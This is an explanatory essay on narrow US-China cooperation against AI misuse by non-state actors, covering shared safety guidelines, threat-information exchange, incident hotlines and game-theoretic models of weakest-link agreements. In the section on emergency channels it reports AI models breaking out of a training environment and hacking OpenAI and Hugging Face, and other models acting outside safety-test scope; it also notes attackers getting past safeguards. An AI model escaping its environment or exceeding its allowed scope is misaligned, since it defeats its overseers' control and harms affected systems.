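# Narrow international cooperation on AI: agreements limited to dangers that rival states share

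## What narrow cooperation means and what it is meant to prevent

In narrow cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI), states work together on a short list of problems that each wants solved for its own reasons. It leaves out most of what AI governance usually covers, such as privacy, discrimination, employment and the military balance. Its advocates tend to begin with misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, criminal gangs or lone attackers. The United States and China develop most of the leading models, and Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* argues that both would benefit from restraining such actors.

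Narrow cooperation rests on an apparent overlap in what governments fear. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), names four dangers that recur in the policies of otherwise dissimilar governments: cyberattacks that escalate, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it, is the most disputed of the four. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) treats hacking and biological misuse as the logical places to start.

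### Why a state might fear a small group

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers build one by running very large amounts of data through a network of simple processing units and repeatedly adjusting the strength of the connections between them. The final connection strengths, stored as numbers, are the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing. A criminal gang is therefore unlikely to be able to build a frontier model, but it could use one by opening an account with the developer, buying access from an illicit reseller, stealing the weights, or downloading weights that a developer has published.

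Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, or limit who may use it. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can train the model to refuse, filter questions and answers, and close the accounts of known attackers. All of these measures can fail. In tests reported in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are even harder to protect because users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it, and the developer cannot take it back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. If that gap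 holds, an ability that a company withholds today will be free to download within about a year.

The danger of giving someone an AI model depends on what analysts call uplift, which is how much more harm the person can do with it than with other available means, such as an ordinary internet search. Researchers measure uplift by comparing how people do on the same task with and without the AI system. In biology they use harmless stand-ins, such as culturing a low-risk bacterium, because even studying how AI helps someone build a weapon could breach national security law or the treaties that ban such weapons. Bengio and colleagues recount in the *International AI Safety Report* that early studies found small effects or none, while in a later one, models without the relevant safeguards gave participants substantial help with stand-ins for acquiring a biological weapon. The early studies had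 small samples and soon became outdated. The report covers research only up to December 2025, so even the later study tested models weaker than today's.

An attacker who knows how to make a weapon still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Some experts think these remain serious obstacles for novices. Specialists also disagree about whether AI helps beginners more, because they could attempt what was once beyond them, or trained people, because they would work faster.

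Assessing the danger from hacking depends less on proxies, because the attacks are already happening. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers paired automated hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency saw no new capability in their tools, but AI made the attacks faster, more persistent, cheaper and larger in scale. Those gains can matter a great deal when so many old flaws remain open. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a speech that attackers can now find and exploit, at a scale once unimaginable, flaws that organisations have tolerated for years, as reported by Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented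 rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecast AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

States already employ skilled hackers and run well-equipped laboratories, so a model that supplies expertise helps them less than it helps a group with neither. A government that attacks also has territory, trade and a population that its victim can retaliate against. A small group may have none of these, or may not care about losing them. But Bengio and colleagues found both state-linked attackers and criminal groups using AI in their operations, and a victim may not know at once which it faces. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), US and Chinese experts warned that if an AI system launched a military cyber operation or interfered with a nuclear command network,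 leaders might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

### Three senses of "narrow"

An agreement can be narrow in the problems it covers, the states that join it, or what it obliges them to do, and these vary independently. The Biological Weapons Convention covers one class of weapon, is open to any state and legally binds its members. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, invites every country to discuss almost anything about AI and commits none of them to action. The AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 involve only those two states and place very light duties on them. The incident channel is an agreed line through which governments alert each other to serious AI incidents.

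Cooperation is narrow in scope when it covers few problems, however strict its obligations are. Critics who call narrow agreements weak are often objecting to the obligations rather than the scope. An agreement on a single danger can include inspections and penalties, which makes it stricter than a broad agreement that only states good intentions. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, proposed combining broad and narrow scope in a framework convention that would cover a wide range of issues but impose specific duties only on those where states already converge.

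How many states need to join depends on the problem. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that no single body could govern AI and predicted a patchwork of overlapping institutions, some open to all states and others limited to small groups that share aims, hold the relevant capabilities or can move faster. An agreement between two countries may be enough while only they have the capability in question, but not once others can supply it.

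Obligations under narrow agreements range from naming an emergency contact to complying with a treaty. The lightest only require governments to share information. Xiao suggests starting with AI emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. The September arrangement goes only a little further, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement. The American text, quoted by Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, provides for an exchange of views and a channel for incidents involving "super intelligence" (SI), which has been the Trump administration's official name for AI since September 2026 and does not here mean AI beyond human ability. Lonergan notes that the arrangement cannot be enforced or verified. She classes it not as arms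 control but as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other.

A joint statement of principle is a slightly stronger commitment, since a government that goes back on it does so in public. In 2024 the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Common practices go further than statements, and each state can write them into its own rules without a treaty. The GCSP commentary proposes several, including tests for dangerous capabilities before a model's release and reports of serious incidents within about 72 hours. Binding treaties are the strongest commitment, but they do not always include a way to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no inspectorate, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention.

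### Why broad agreement is hard

More ambitious proposals range from new UN institutions to an agreed slowdown in frontier development. They are difficult to achieve because the main parties want different things from AI rules, and one of them, the United States, objects to global rules as such. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), head of the White House science and technology office, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be local, and that a preoccupation with speculative risks entrenches established companies and shuts developing countries out. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes the United States as alone in pushing back at the United Nations while other countries mostly called for cooperation. The United States was sceptical even of voluntary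 compacts.

The European Union has taken nearly the opposite course, with a binding AI Act that sets stricter rules for riskier uses and aims to protect fundamental rights. China also regulates its companies strictly, though the Carnegie Endowment judged in 2024 that its main motive was to control information. Abroad, China presents itself as a champion of access to AI. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that China's representative in Geneva wanted the UN to be the main channel, more help for countries building their own AI capacity, and a right for each country to choose AI products without pressure to take sides.

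For many developing countries, access to AI is the central issue. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) records calls at the same meeting to bridge the digital divide. Kratsios also acknowledged the problem and named finance and technical skill as the barriers, but his remedy was for countries to buy American technology with the help of American loans and advice. A treaty that satisfied all of these parties would have to settle trade, development and civil rights as well as safety.

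Most existing commitments are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write them into law. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. According to *Second key update*, from Australia's Department of Industry, implementation can be mixed and is difficult for outsiders to verify. An American executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing. Most international bodies lack enforcement powers, as Chatham House observes, and the UN's reliance on consensus risks weakening any text to what its least willing members will accept.

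Seven months after Kratsios's speech, the same administration accepted the dialogue and incident channel with China. A channel between two governments creates no global regulator and places no limits on American companies, which presumably made it easier to accept. Advocates of narrow agreements hope that small steps like this will grow. The GCSP commentary cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, and traces all three to limited, practical efforts to reduce risk. Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026) similarly recommends working through existing frameworks in specific domains, keeping autonomy in sensitive areas and extending what succeeds. The GCSP examples show that small agreements can grow, but they are little help in judging how often such agreements stay small or take away the pressure for larger ones.

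### Five questions to ask of each case

Rivals can fear the same thing and still have little reason to act together. It helps to ask first whether each side would lose from the harm. A contagious engineered pathogen would threaten every country, so biological weapons are the easy case. Hacking is less straightforward, because a gang that robs only foreign banks may be a nuisance to the government of the country where it lives, or may be useful to it. Much depends on who the likely victims are, and two governments can issue identical statements about a danger while expecting different victims.

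States that share a danger don't need an agreement if each can protect itself alone. A country that repairs the software in its own power grid, for example, is safer whatever its rival does. But restricting its own AI models helps a country much less if attackers can download an equally capable one from abroad. This second case is a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful participant determines how well everyone is protected. In the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio and colleagues similarly call the misuse of open-weight models a matter of shared international interest, because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release.

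Another consideration is whether helping a rival means giving up a competitive advantage. Governments often care about relative gains, meaning advantage measured against a rival, and may refuse a deal that is good for both sides if it helps the rival more. Bengio and colleagues maintain that shared safety research often gives up little or no competitive advantage, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property. That exception could be large, because a demanding test of whether a model can break into a power station may also help a rival train a model that can. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, doubted that either country would give up its own use of AI to exploit software flaws unknown to the maker, persuade people to become intelligence sources, or disrupt an enemy's AI systems. A government gives up much less by promising to keep such tools from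 criminals than by promising to forgo them, which explains a good part of the appeal of starting with non-state actors.

Verification, or checking that another party is keeping its commitments, is difficult for AI because a model's weights are computer files, which are easy to copy and hard to count from outside. Measuring the computation used in training partly helps. Frameworks in South Korea and China use a reference point near 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, to help identify the most powerful systems. Such a threshold shows which models deserve scrutiny but not what safeguards a developer has applied, and governments would have to revise it as better methods let smaller training runs produce equally dangerous models.

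The remaining question is whether someone can control access at some point, such as a material or a supplier. Anyone who wants to make a modified pathogen will probably find it easiest to order synthetic DNA, and the companies that fill such orders can screen them. The computing clusters that train frontier models are another possible control point, since the most powerful are in the United States and China. A hacker, however, needs only a computer, a connection and a model, and a developer can control access to the model only while it keeps the weights private.

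## The Brookings and Tsinghua proposal for joint action against misuse by non-state actors

American and Chinese experts worked out a detailed version of the narrow agenda in unofficial talks. In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, in Beijing, opened a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, in which experts and former officials meet without speaking for their governments. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They met in neutral countries, and Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy,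 had led the American delegation for about two years by the time of an event transcribed by Brookings (2025).

Participants in such talks can propose ideas that either government can disown. R. David Edelman, an American participant, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other on these issues. The delegations published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024, and Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant quoted by China Daily, said the work on definitions helped identify where the two sides see risk differently. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* credits nongovernmental participants with a larger achievement, sustaining the contacts that led to the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Brookings is judging its own work there, and an outsider cannot easily tell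 how much the officials would have achieved on their own.

In early 2026 Brookings published four essays by members of the two delegations on whether their countries could act together against the misuse of AI by non-state actors. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who studies Chinese technology and industrial policy, wrote the first, building on remarks by Kahl. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence scholar at Brookings, and two Chinese participants, Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng, replied to it.

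### The shared-interest argument

Chan's premises are that leading models and computing clusters are concentrated in the United States and China, and that both countries are potential targets, since an attacker with a capable model could go after either one's power grid or banks. If both hold, the two governments together can reach most of the supply of models and computing power, and each has a selfish reason to do so.

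The argument depends on very little goodwill between the two countries. Chan restated it in Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a written interview from before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He said that the two countries could keep competing vigorously in AI and need not trust each other broadly or compromise on national interests. From the Chinese side, Qi similarly denies that action against malicious groups is a concession to a rival. In an interview reported in Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026), Fred Teng, head of the America China Public Affairs Institute, called such cooperation "responsible self-protection". He would limit it to shared risks, such as AI-enabled cybercrime.

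The premise about targets holds better for some dangers than for others. One government may welcome a deepfake that embarrasses the other, for instance. Chan lists seven kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, deepfakes, phishing, biological and chemical weapons, gathering data on targets, attack planning and autonomous weapons. His proposed restrictions on models cover only cyber, chemical and biological assistance. He doesn't explain why the restrictions are narrower than the list, though they leave out disinformation, where the two governments would have trouble agreeing on what to suppress.

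Some of the Chinese participants want a broader agenda. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, proposes that the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers", and includes terrorism and biosecurity among the risks. But Sun also wants them to discuss unemployment and the ethics of AI, and to apply AI to climate and development, while denying that the aim is a "G2" in which the two would run the world. Chan expected Xi to seek some limit on American efforts to hold back China's AI industry, which an agreement about terrorists and hackers would not give Xi. Such an agreement might still be worth having, but the two sides could disagree about whether it was a first step or the whole deal.

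### Common safety guidelines

Common guidelines would address what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive system in either country. If an American model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent but an equally capable Chinese model answers, the refusal protects nobody, including Americans. Under the guidelines, the two governments would agree on which uses are most dangerous and which requests every model should refuse. Each would then apply these minimum standards to its own developers.

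In the May 2026 interview, Chan described the guidelines as nonbinding, a word he had not used in the essay. Nonbinding guidelines are easier to agree on, but each government can decide how much force they have at home. Beijing could require Chinese companies to follow them, while Washington might only recommend them.

Adopting the same rules would not make all models equally safe either. Two developers can both forbid help with nerve agents, but if one's model is much easier to trick, an attacker would choose that model. To close this gap, the governments would need a common way of testing models as well as a shared list of forbidden subjects.

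Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own ability to build safe systems and limited contacts help both to learn. It puts less emphasis on having the two countries do the same things. It argues that leading scientists in both countries do not know how to keep more powerful AI safe, so finding better methods matters more than agreeing on present ones. To prevent misuse, though, safeguards in both countries have to improve at roughly the same pace. If American safeguards improve quickly and Chinese ones slowly, attackers move to the Chinese models and both countries remain exposed.

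### Sharing information on threat actors

Chan's second measure is to exchange information about attempts to misuse models. A developer that caught someone trying to build a cyberweapon could report what the person asked, how the model answered and what the person seemed to want. Government agencies or industry groups would pass a version of the report to the other country, whose developers could search for the same pattern and adjust their defences.

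The exchange could reveal misuse that neither country would see alone. For example, an attacker might ask an American model for one part of a plan and a Chinese model for the rest, so that each developer saw only a part that looked harmless. Chan points to earlier cooperation on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, but concedes that it was limited.

His essay proposes that governments share information about the individuals or groups possibly involved, while in the interview he mentions only categories of threat actors. This is a substantial retreat, and probably a sensible one. Names can lead to arrests, and governments that disagree about who is a terrorist may be reluctant to share them. A description of a technique is less sensitive in that respect and would still help a company improve its filters, although it could also teach the recipient a new way to attack.

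A harder problem is that the sender may not know whether it has caught a criminal or a spy. According to a discussion summarised in American Security Project's *Event Recap*, Chinese state-sponsored hackers use AI in ways that make it difficult to tell espionage from crime. If an American company reported suspicious activity and the hacker turned out to work for Beijing, the Chinese government would learn which of its operations the Americans had detected. A Chinese company that reported a hacker working for Washington would create the same problem. Each country therefore has reason to hold back the ambiguous cases, which may be the ones where a second set of records would help most.

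### Emergency channels

The third measure is a set of formal and informal hotlines for crises. Chan gives the example of a group that attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from the other. The victim could ask the other country for an explanation before retaliating. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, worries more generally that governments will mistake AI malfunctions for hostile acts.

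In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Evaluators later found models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot acting outside the intended scope of safety tests. If the July swarm had reached a Chinese hospital, Beijing would have seen an intrusion by a leading American company's systems. The case falls outside a strict reading of Chan's subject because no terrorist was involved, but the same telephone call would have been useful.

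Denying an attack over a hotline does little good unless the caller can add something the other side can check, such as server records or the shutdown of the machines involved, since a guilty government would deny the attack too. Chan therefore says that each country would need institutions at home to give technical and political support. The person who answers must be able to find out quickly what a private company's systems are doing and have the authority to tell a rival. Chan also wants officials to use the channel in quiet periods to discuss new risks, which would give them practice before a crisis.

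The governments have taken up this measure more visibly than the others. They agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, and Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* announced a November discussion of how they were proceeding with it.

### Objections from within the dialogue

O'Hanlon endorses Chan's measures but doubts they will be enough. Biological laboratories and computers are harder for arms inspectors to find than missile silos and enrichment plants, which are large and distinctive. O'Hanlon gives the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification as an example of this difficulty. He sees promise in checking people who want to use advanced equipment for making DNA, and in "societal verification" of leading scientists' work, which relies on colleagues and other members of the public to notice and report violations.

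O'Hanlon's larger doubt is about the great powers themselves, because he thinks efforts against illicit groups will probably succeed only if those powers act with a shared purpose and refrain from using advanced technologies against one another. He ends with what he calls a provocation, that China and Taiwan should find a formula for coexistence within the lifetimes of most of his readers. If he is right, the United States and China cannot keep a small area of cooperation separate from their main dispute, as Chan proposes. The Track II talks lasted through years of tension, and Edelman recalls that Washington and Moscow also discussed vital security interests during the Cold War. Those examples show that rivals can keep talking, but O'Hanlon was asking whether they could jointly stop a hidden group, which requires much more.

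Qi, an associate professor at Peking University, is more hopeful and sets three conditions for cooperation. It should address specific high-risk uses, such as hacking hospital networks or designing pathogens, so that the two countries need not agree about politics. It should proceed in small, separate steps, starting with parallel safety practices, limited technical exchanges and joint discussion of scenarios. It must leave room for economic development, and so avoid broad restrictions that would keep poorer countries from using AI.

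The last condition is hard to reconcile with the others. A list of dangerous uses can be short and technical, but deciding who may have advanced AI reopens much of the wider argument over trade and development that a narrow agreement was supposed to avoid. Qi's answer is proportionality, which means restricting the dangerous application and leaving lawful uses alone. This is easier with a request for a pathogen recipe than with a request to find flaws in software, because a defender and an attacker might phrase the second request in the same words.

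According to Qi, AI tools for designing organisms are most dangerous when laboratory oversight is poor and materials are easy to obtain across borders. A government could therefore reduce the danger by improving laboratory oversight, even if the models stayed the same. Qi also thinks commitments between states will not be enough, because models, data and staff move through companies and research communities. Qi suggests public health as a parallel, since laboratories, companies and international bodies help governments detect outbreaks.

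Zheng disputes Chan's premise about supply, arguing that the concentration of frontier development in two countries does not give them lasting control because others can copy AI and deploy it cheaply. Zheng contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where states could restrict rare materials. Cooperation between the two powers is therefore necessary but far from sufficient, in Zheng's view. Zheng recommends that they reopen official talks focused on non-state actors, agree on "red lines" and persuade other countries to adopt them, and then use the United Nations to specify what every state must do to prevent misuse.

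Zheng, like Chan, sees cooperation on non-state actors as easier than most security questions because it does not depend on the balance of power. It aims to keep dangerous abilities from third parties while leaving each country's own AI development alone. Much of the argument relies on the assumption that the balance of power does not matter here, and a small calculation helps to show when that holds.

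### The weakest link in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose two states are the only suppliers of AI models good enough to help attackers. Each decides whether to be strict or lax about safeguards without knowing what the other will do. Attackers use the laxer supplier and strike both states. Each state loses 100 a year if either supplier is lax and 40 if both are strict, because some attacks still succeed. Being strict costs a state 20 a year in safety work and lost business.

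The table gives the yearly result for one state. The other state faces the same choices and results.

| This state's choice | The other state is strict | The other state is lax |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strict | −60 | −120 |
| Lax | −100 | −100 |

When both states are strict, each loses 40 to attacks and spends 20 on safeguards, for a total of −60. If one state relaxed its safeguards, it would save 20 but lose another 60 to attacks, ending at −100. When both are lax, each ends at −100. If one state became strict alone, it would spend 20, stop no attacks and end at −120. Both outcomes are stable because neither state gains by changing course alone, but both much prefer the first.

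A state's best choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to the other state being strict. Being strict yields −60 if the other state is also strict and −120 if it is lax, an average of −120 + 60*p*. Being lax yields −100 in either case. Strictness is therefore the better choice when 60*p* is greater than 20, or when *p* is above 1/3.

Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a game-theoretic benchmark for AI safety risks, treats adopting safe practices as a stag hunt and racing for capability as a prisoner's dilemma. Players in a stag hunt need only a credible reason to expect cooperation, while those in a prisoner's dilemma need some way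 to punish or prevent defection.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the weakest-link rule into the study of public goods, which are benefits people enjoy whether or not they contributed. Hirshleifer (1983) showed in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that people undersupply these goods less severely under this rule than when everyone's contributions add up, because nobody can rely on others to make up for their own neglect. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found that people behaved much as it predicted.

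The participants in those experiments moved in sequence. In the example above, if one state became strict and the other could see it, the second would follow, because following would give it −60 instead of −100. The first state could foresee this and safely begin. But a government cannot easily see how well a rival's safeguards work, so it may have to judge *p* from limited evidence. Chan's information sharing and hotline could help even if they never stopped an attack, by giving each side more reason to think the other takes the problem seriously.

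The threshold of 1/3 is the loss a state takes by being strict, 20, divided by the loss that joint strictness would avert, 60. If being strict meant a loss of 50, a state would need to be more than 83 per cent confident that its rival would also be strict, and above 60 no level of confidence would justify it. The German Marshall Fund's remark that the two countries have different business models matters here, because the same safeguard can be cheap for a company that sells access to its model and ruinous for one that gives the model away. Better safety research would lower the threshold. If the parallel progress that the Carnegie Endowment recommends halved the loss from strictness to 10, the required confidence would fall to 1/6.

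Whether a government joins depends as much on its exposure to the harm as on the cost of being strict. If a gang mostly robbed foreigners, and strictness by both governments would save the gang's home government only 15 a year but cost it 20, that government would not agree to it, however much it trusted its rival.

Not all real attackers will find the laxest supplier or have the skill to use it, so stricter safeguards at one company probably do some good even if another is careless. In such "weaker-link" cases, the smallest contribution matters most, but the others also count. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, found these cases common among cross-border problems and included computer viruses among their examples. A state that went first would then get back part of what it gave up, and the agreement would be somewhat easier to start than the table suggests.

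### When a lax rival gains an advantage

The table leaves out any advantage a lax state might gain over its rival. A lax state could attract customers whose legitimate requests the stricter models refuse, or move engineers from safety work to building the next model. Suppose a state gains this advantage, *g*, only when it is lax and the other is strict. Its result is then −100 + *g*, which is better than the −60 it would get by also being strict if *g* is greater than 40. In that case each state prefers to be lax whatever the other does, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma and both states end up at −100.

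Suspicion can also make the agreement fail when the advantage is smaller, well before either state would gain by cheating. Strictness is now the better choice only if *p* is above 20/(60 − *g*). With *g* at 20, a state must be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will be strict, and with *g* at 30, more than 67 per cent sure.

Quick detection could limit the advantage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) studies a far more ambitious agreement, enforced through devices in AI chips, and finds a similar condition. In its simple model, the agreement is stable if quick detection keeps a defector's chance of winning the race at or below 75 per cent, the participants see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without coordination, and they do not think winning would be vastly better than keeping the balance of power. Those figures are assumptions about a contest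 for dominance, so they do not carry over to refusals of chemical weapons requests. The stakes in Chan's proposal are lower, but a government would also lose less by abandoning it.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that coordination in the race for transformative AI is harder than it was for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It acknowledges that other analysts see even that race as a problem of trust, or assurance problem, at least under some conditions. An agreement about non-state actors is more likely to be an assurance problem, because a country gains little by helping terrorists. But a country may still have lax safeguards because it is rushing to develop AI, which does give it an advantage.

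### When a third supplier is lax

The agreement fails in a different way if a third country or an open-weight model offers attackers the same help. Both states then lose 100 whatever they do, and being strict lowers a state's total from −100 to −120. Neither has any reason to be strict, even if each trusts the other completely. Zheng calls the attackers' method "security arbitrage", which is Chan's idea applied to the whole world.

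This result assumes that the third supplier's model is just as useful as the other two. Suppose it is weaker, so that attackers who have to rely on it cause a loss of 70. If both states are strict, each ends at −90, which is still better than −100, and neither gains by relaxing. But joint strictness now averts a loss of only 30, so the states need more confidence in each other, and *p* has to exceed 2/3. If attacks with the third model cause a loss above 80, joint strictness is no longer worthwhile.

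A two-country agreement therefore gradually loses value as other suppliers catch up, and regains it each time the two countries take the lead in a new ability. Zheng's plan to start with two countries and add others later fits this pattern, provided the others join before their models are capable enough to be dangerous.

### The dispute over relative gains

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about how often states miss a useful agreement because they worry about relative gains, that is, about a rival gaining more than they do. Realists, who stress that no higher authority protects states from one another, think it happens often. Open University's *Relative gains* quotes the realist Joseph Grieco, who argues that states guard their relative capabilities because their survival may depend on them. It also quotes Kenneth Waltz, another realist, who argues that even large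 gains for both parties will not produce cooperation while each fears how the other will use its increased strength. This fear is plausible for AI, since *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) reports that both China and the United States regard AI as a key factor in the future balance of military power.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that such concerns obstruct agreements between two states, but argued that they matter much less when the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. The invented numbers in the first table, which give a lax state no special advantage, can illustrate this if a government also cares about the gap between itself and its rival. It adds *k* points to its own result for each point by which it leads, and subtracts *k* for each point by which it trails. The only gap in the table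 is the 20 that a strict state spends and a lax one saves. A state that deserted a strict partner would therefore score −100 + 20*k*, which beats −60 only if *k* is above 2, meaning that the state cares more than twice as much about the gap as about its own losses.

Rivalry still makes the agreement more fragile, because it raises the required confidence from 1/3 to (1 + *k*)/3. A government that gave the gap and its own losses equal weight would need to be 67 per cent confident in its rival. Shared exposure to attack does protect against concern for relative gains, as Chan and Zheng suppose, but it protects best when the two sides already have some grounds for confidence.

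Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a model to explain a state's concern with relative gains by the constraints it faces rather than by what it wants. For AI, this suggests asking of each agenda item whether the other side could turn it into a weapon. Within the same cooperative programme, a file of prompts that defeated a rival's safeguards is more dangerous to give away than an emergency telephone number, which is useless for an attack.

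In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell had left out important reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that concern for relative gains weakens as the number of states grows.

Another criticism is that the debate mislabels an ordinary quarrel over terms. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) found little evidence that the United States, Europe and Japan bargained hard in trade talks because they feared later threats or extortion. They may just have wanted a better deal. In his reading of the early Cold War, monitoring problems did hold back arms control, but disagreement over terms was the greater obstacle. He also warned that a study of actual negotiations can miss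 cases in which nobody tried to negotiate because any agreement looked unenforceable.

Hard bargaining could delay even an agreement that both sides want. Suppose that Washington and Beijing each draft guidelines, and that complying lowers a country's annual payoff by 10 under its own draft and by 30 under the other's. Each state's payoff is then −50 under its own draft and −70 under its rival's. Both should prefer either draft to no agreement, which leaves them at −100. Yet a government that expects its rival to give way within a year may decide to wait. Compared with accepting the rival's draft at once, it loses 30 during the year of delay and gains 20 in each later year, so waiting leaves it better off if the agreement then lasts more than eighteen months. If both governments reason this way, they can remain at −100 for a long time.

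Fearon argues that states bargain harder over agreements they expect to bind them for long. Chan's decision to call the guidelines nonbinding therefore makes good sense, since neither government would have much reason to argue over the wording. The drawback is that each also has less reason to believe the other will comply. Zhiqun Zhu, a political scientist at Bucknell University, said in an interview that agreeing on where and how AI may be used would be "a tall order", though he thought the need urgent.

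Adding participants also has opposing effects. By Snidal's reasoning, a wider agreement should suffer less from rivalry, because one competitor's gain matters less when there are many. But a weakest-link agreement needs every capable supplier to be strict. If the numbers in the first table applied to a larger group, and a state judged each of the others separately, it would need to be 58 per cent sure that each would be strict if there were two others, 80 per cent if there were five and 90 per cent if there were ten.

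## Two studies of what the United States and China could safely share

Governments that want to compare safeguards must decide what they can tell each other without helping a rival's hackers, weapons programmes or AI companies. Two studies from 2025 are relevant to that decision. One assessed the risks of working with a rival on different kinds of AI safety research, and the other searched American and Chinese documents for concerns the two countries share. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum was a lead author of both.

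### Four kinds of joint research and their risks

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons why rivals have worked together on sensitive technology. Some dangers are beyond any one state's control, such as money laundering through cryptocurrency, which the United States and China agreed to fight together. Rivals may want to make each other's behaviour more predictable, as members of the Open Skies Treaty did by allowing unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. Some projects, like the International Space Station, cost more than any single country wants to pay. And a country with a technical lead may share safety technology with its rival to make itself safer.

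In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about American weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes from Jeffrey Ding's history of such transfers that sharing more complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side may expose its secrets while explaining it. Much AI safety work is probably of this more complex kind.

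Bucknall and colleagues weigh four risks of joint work. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, since some techniques that make a model safer also make it more useful. It could help the rival more than one's own side, which is the relative-gains worry. It could expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI, for example if researchers need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how well a model could attack it. Finally, a partner could use the project to cause harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor, a secret means of access, in shared software.

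The table gives their rating of each risk in four areas of research.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
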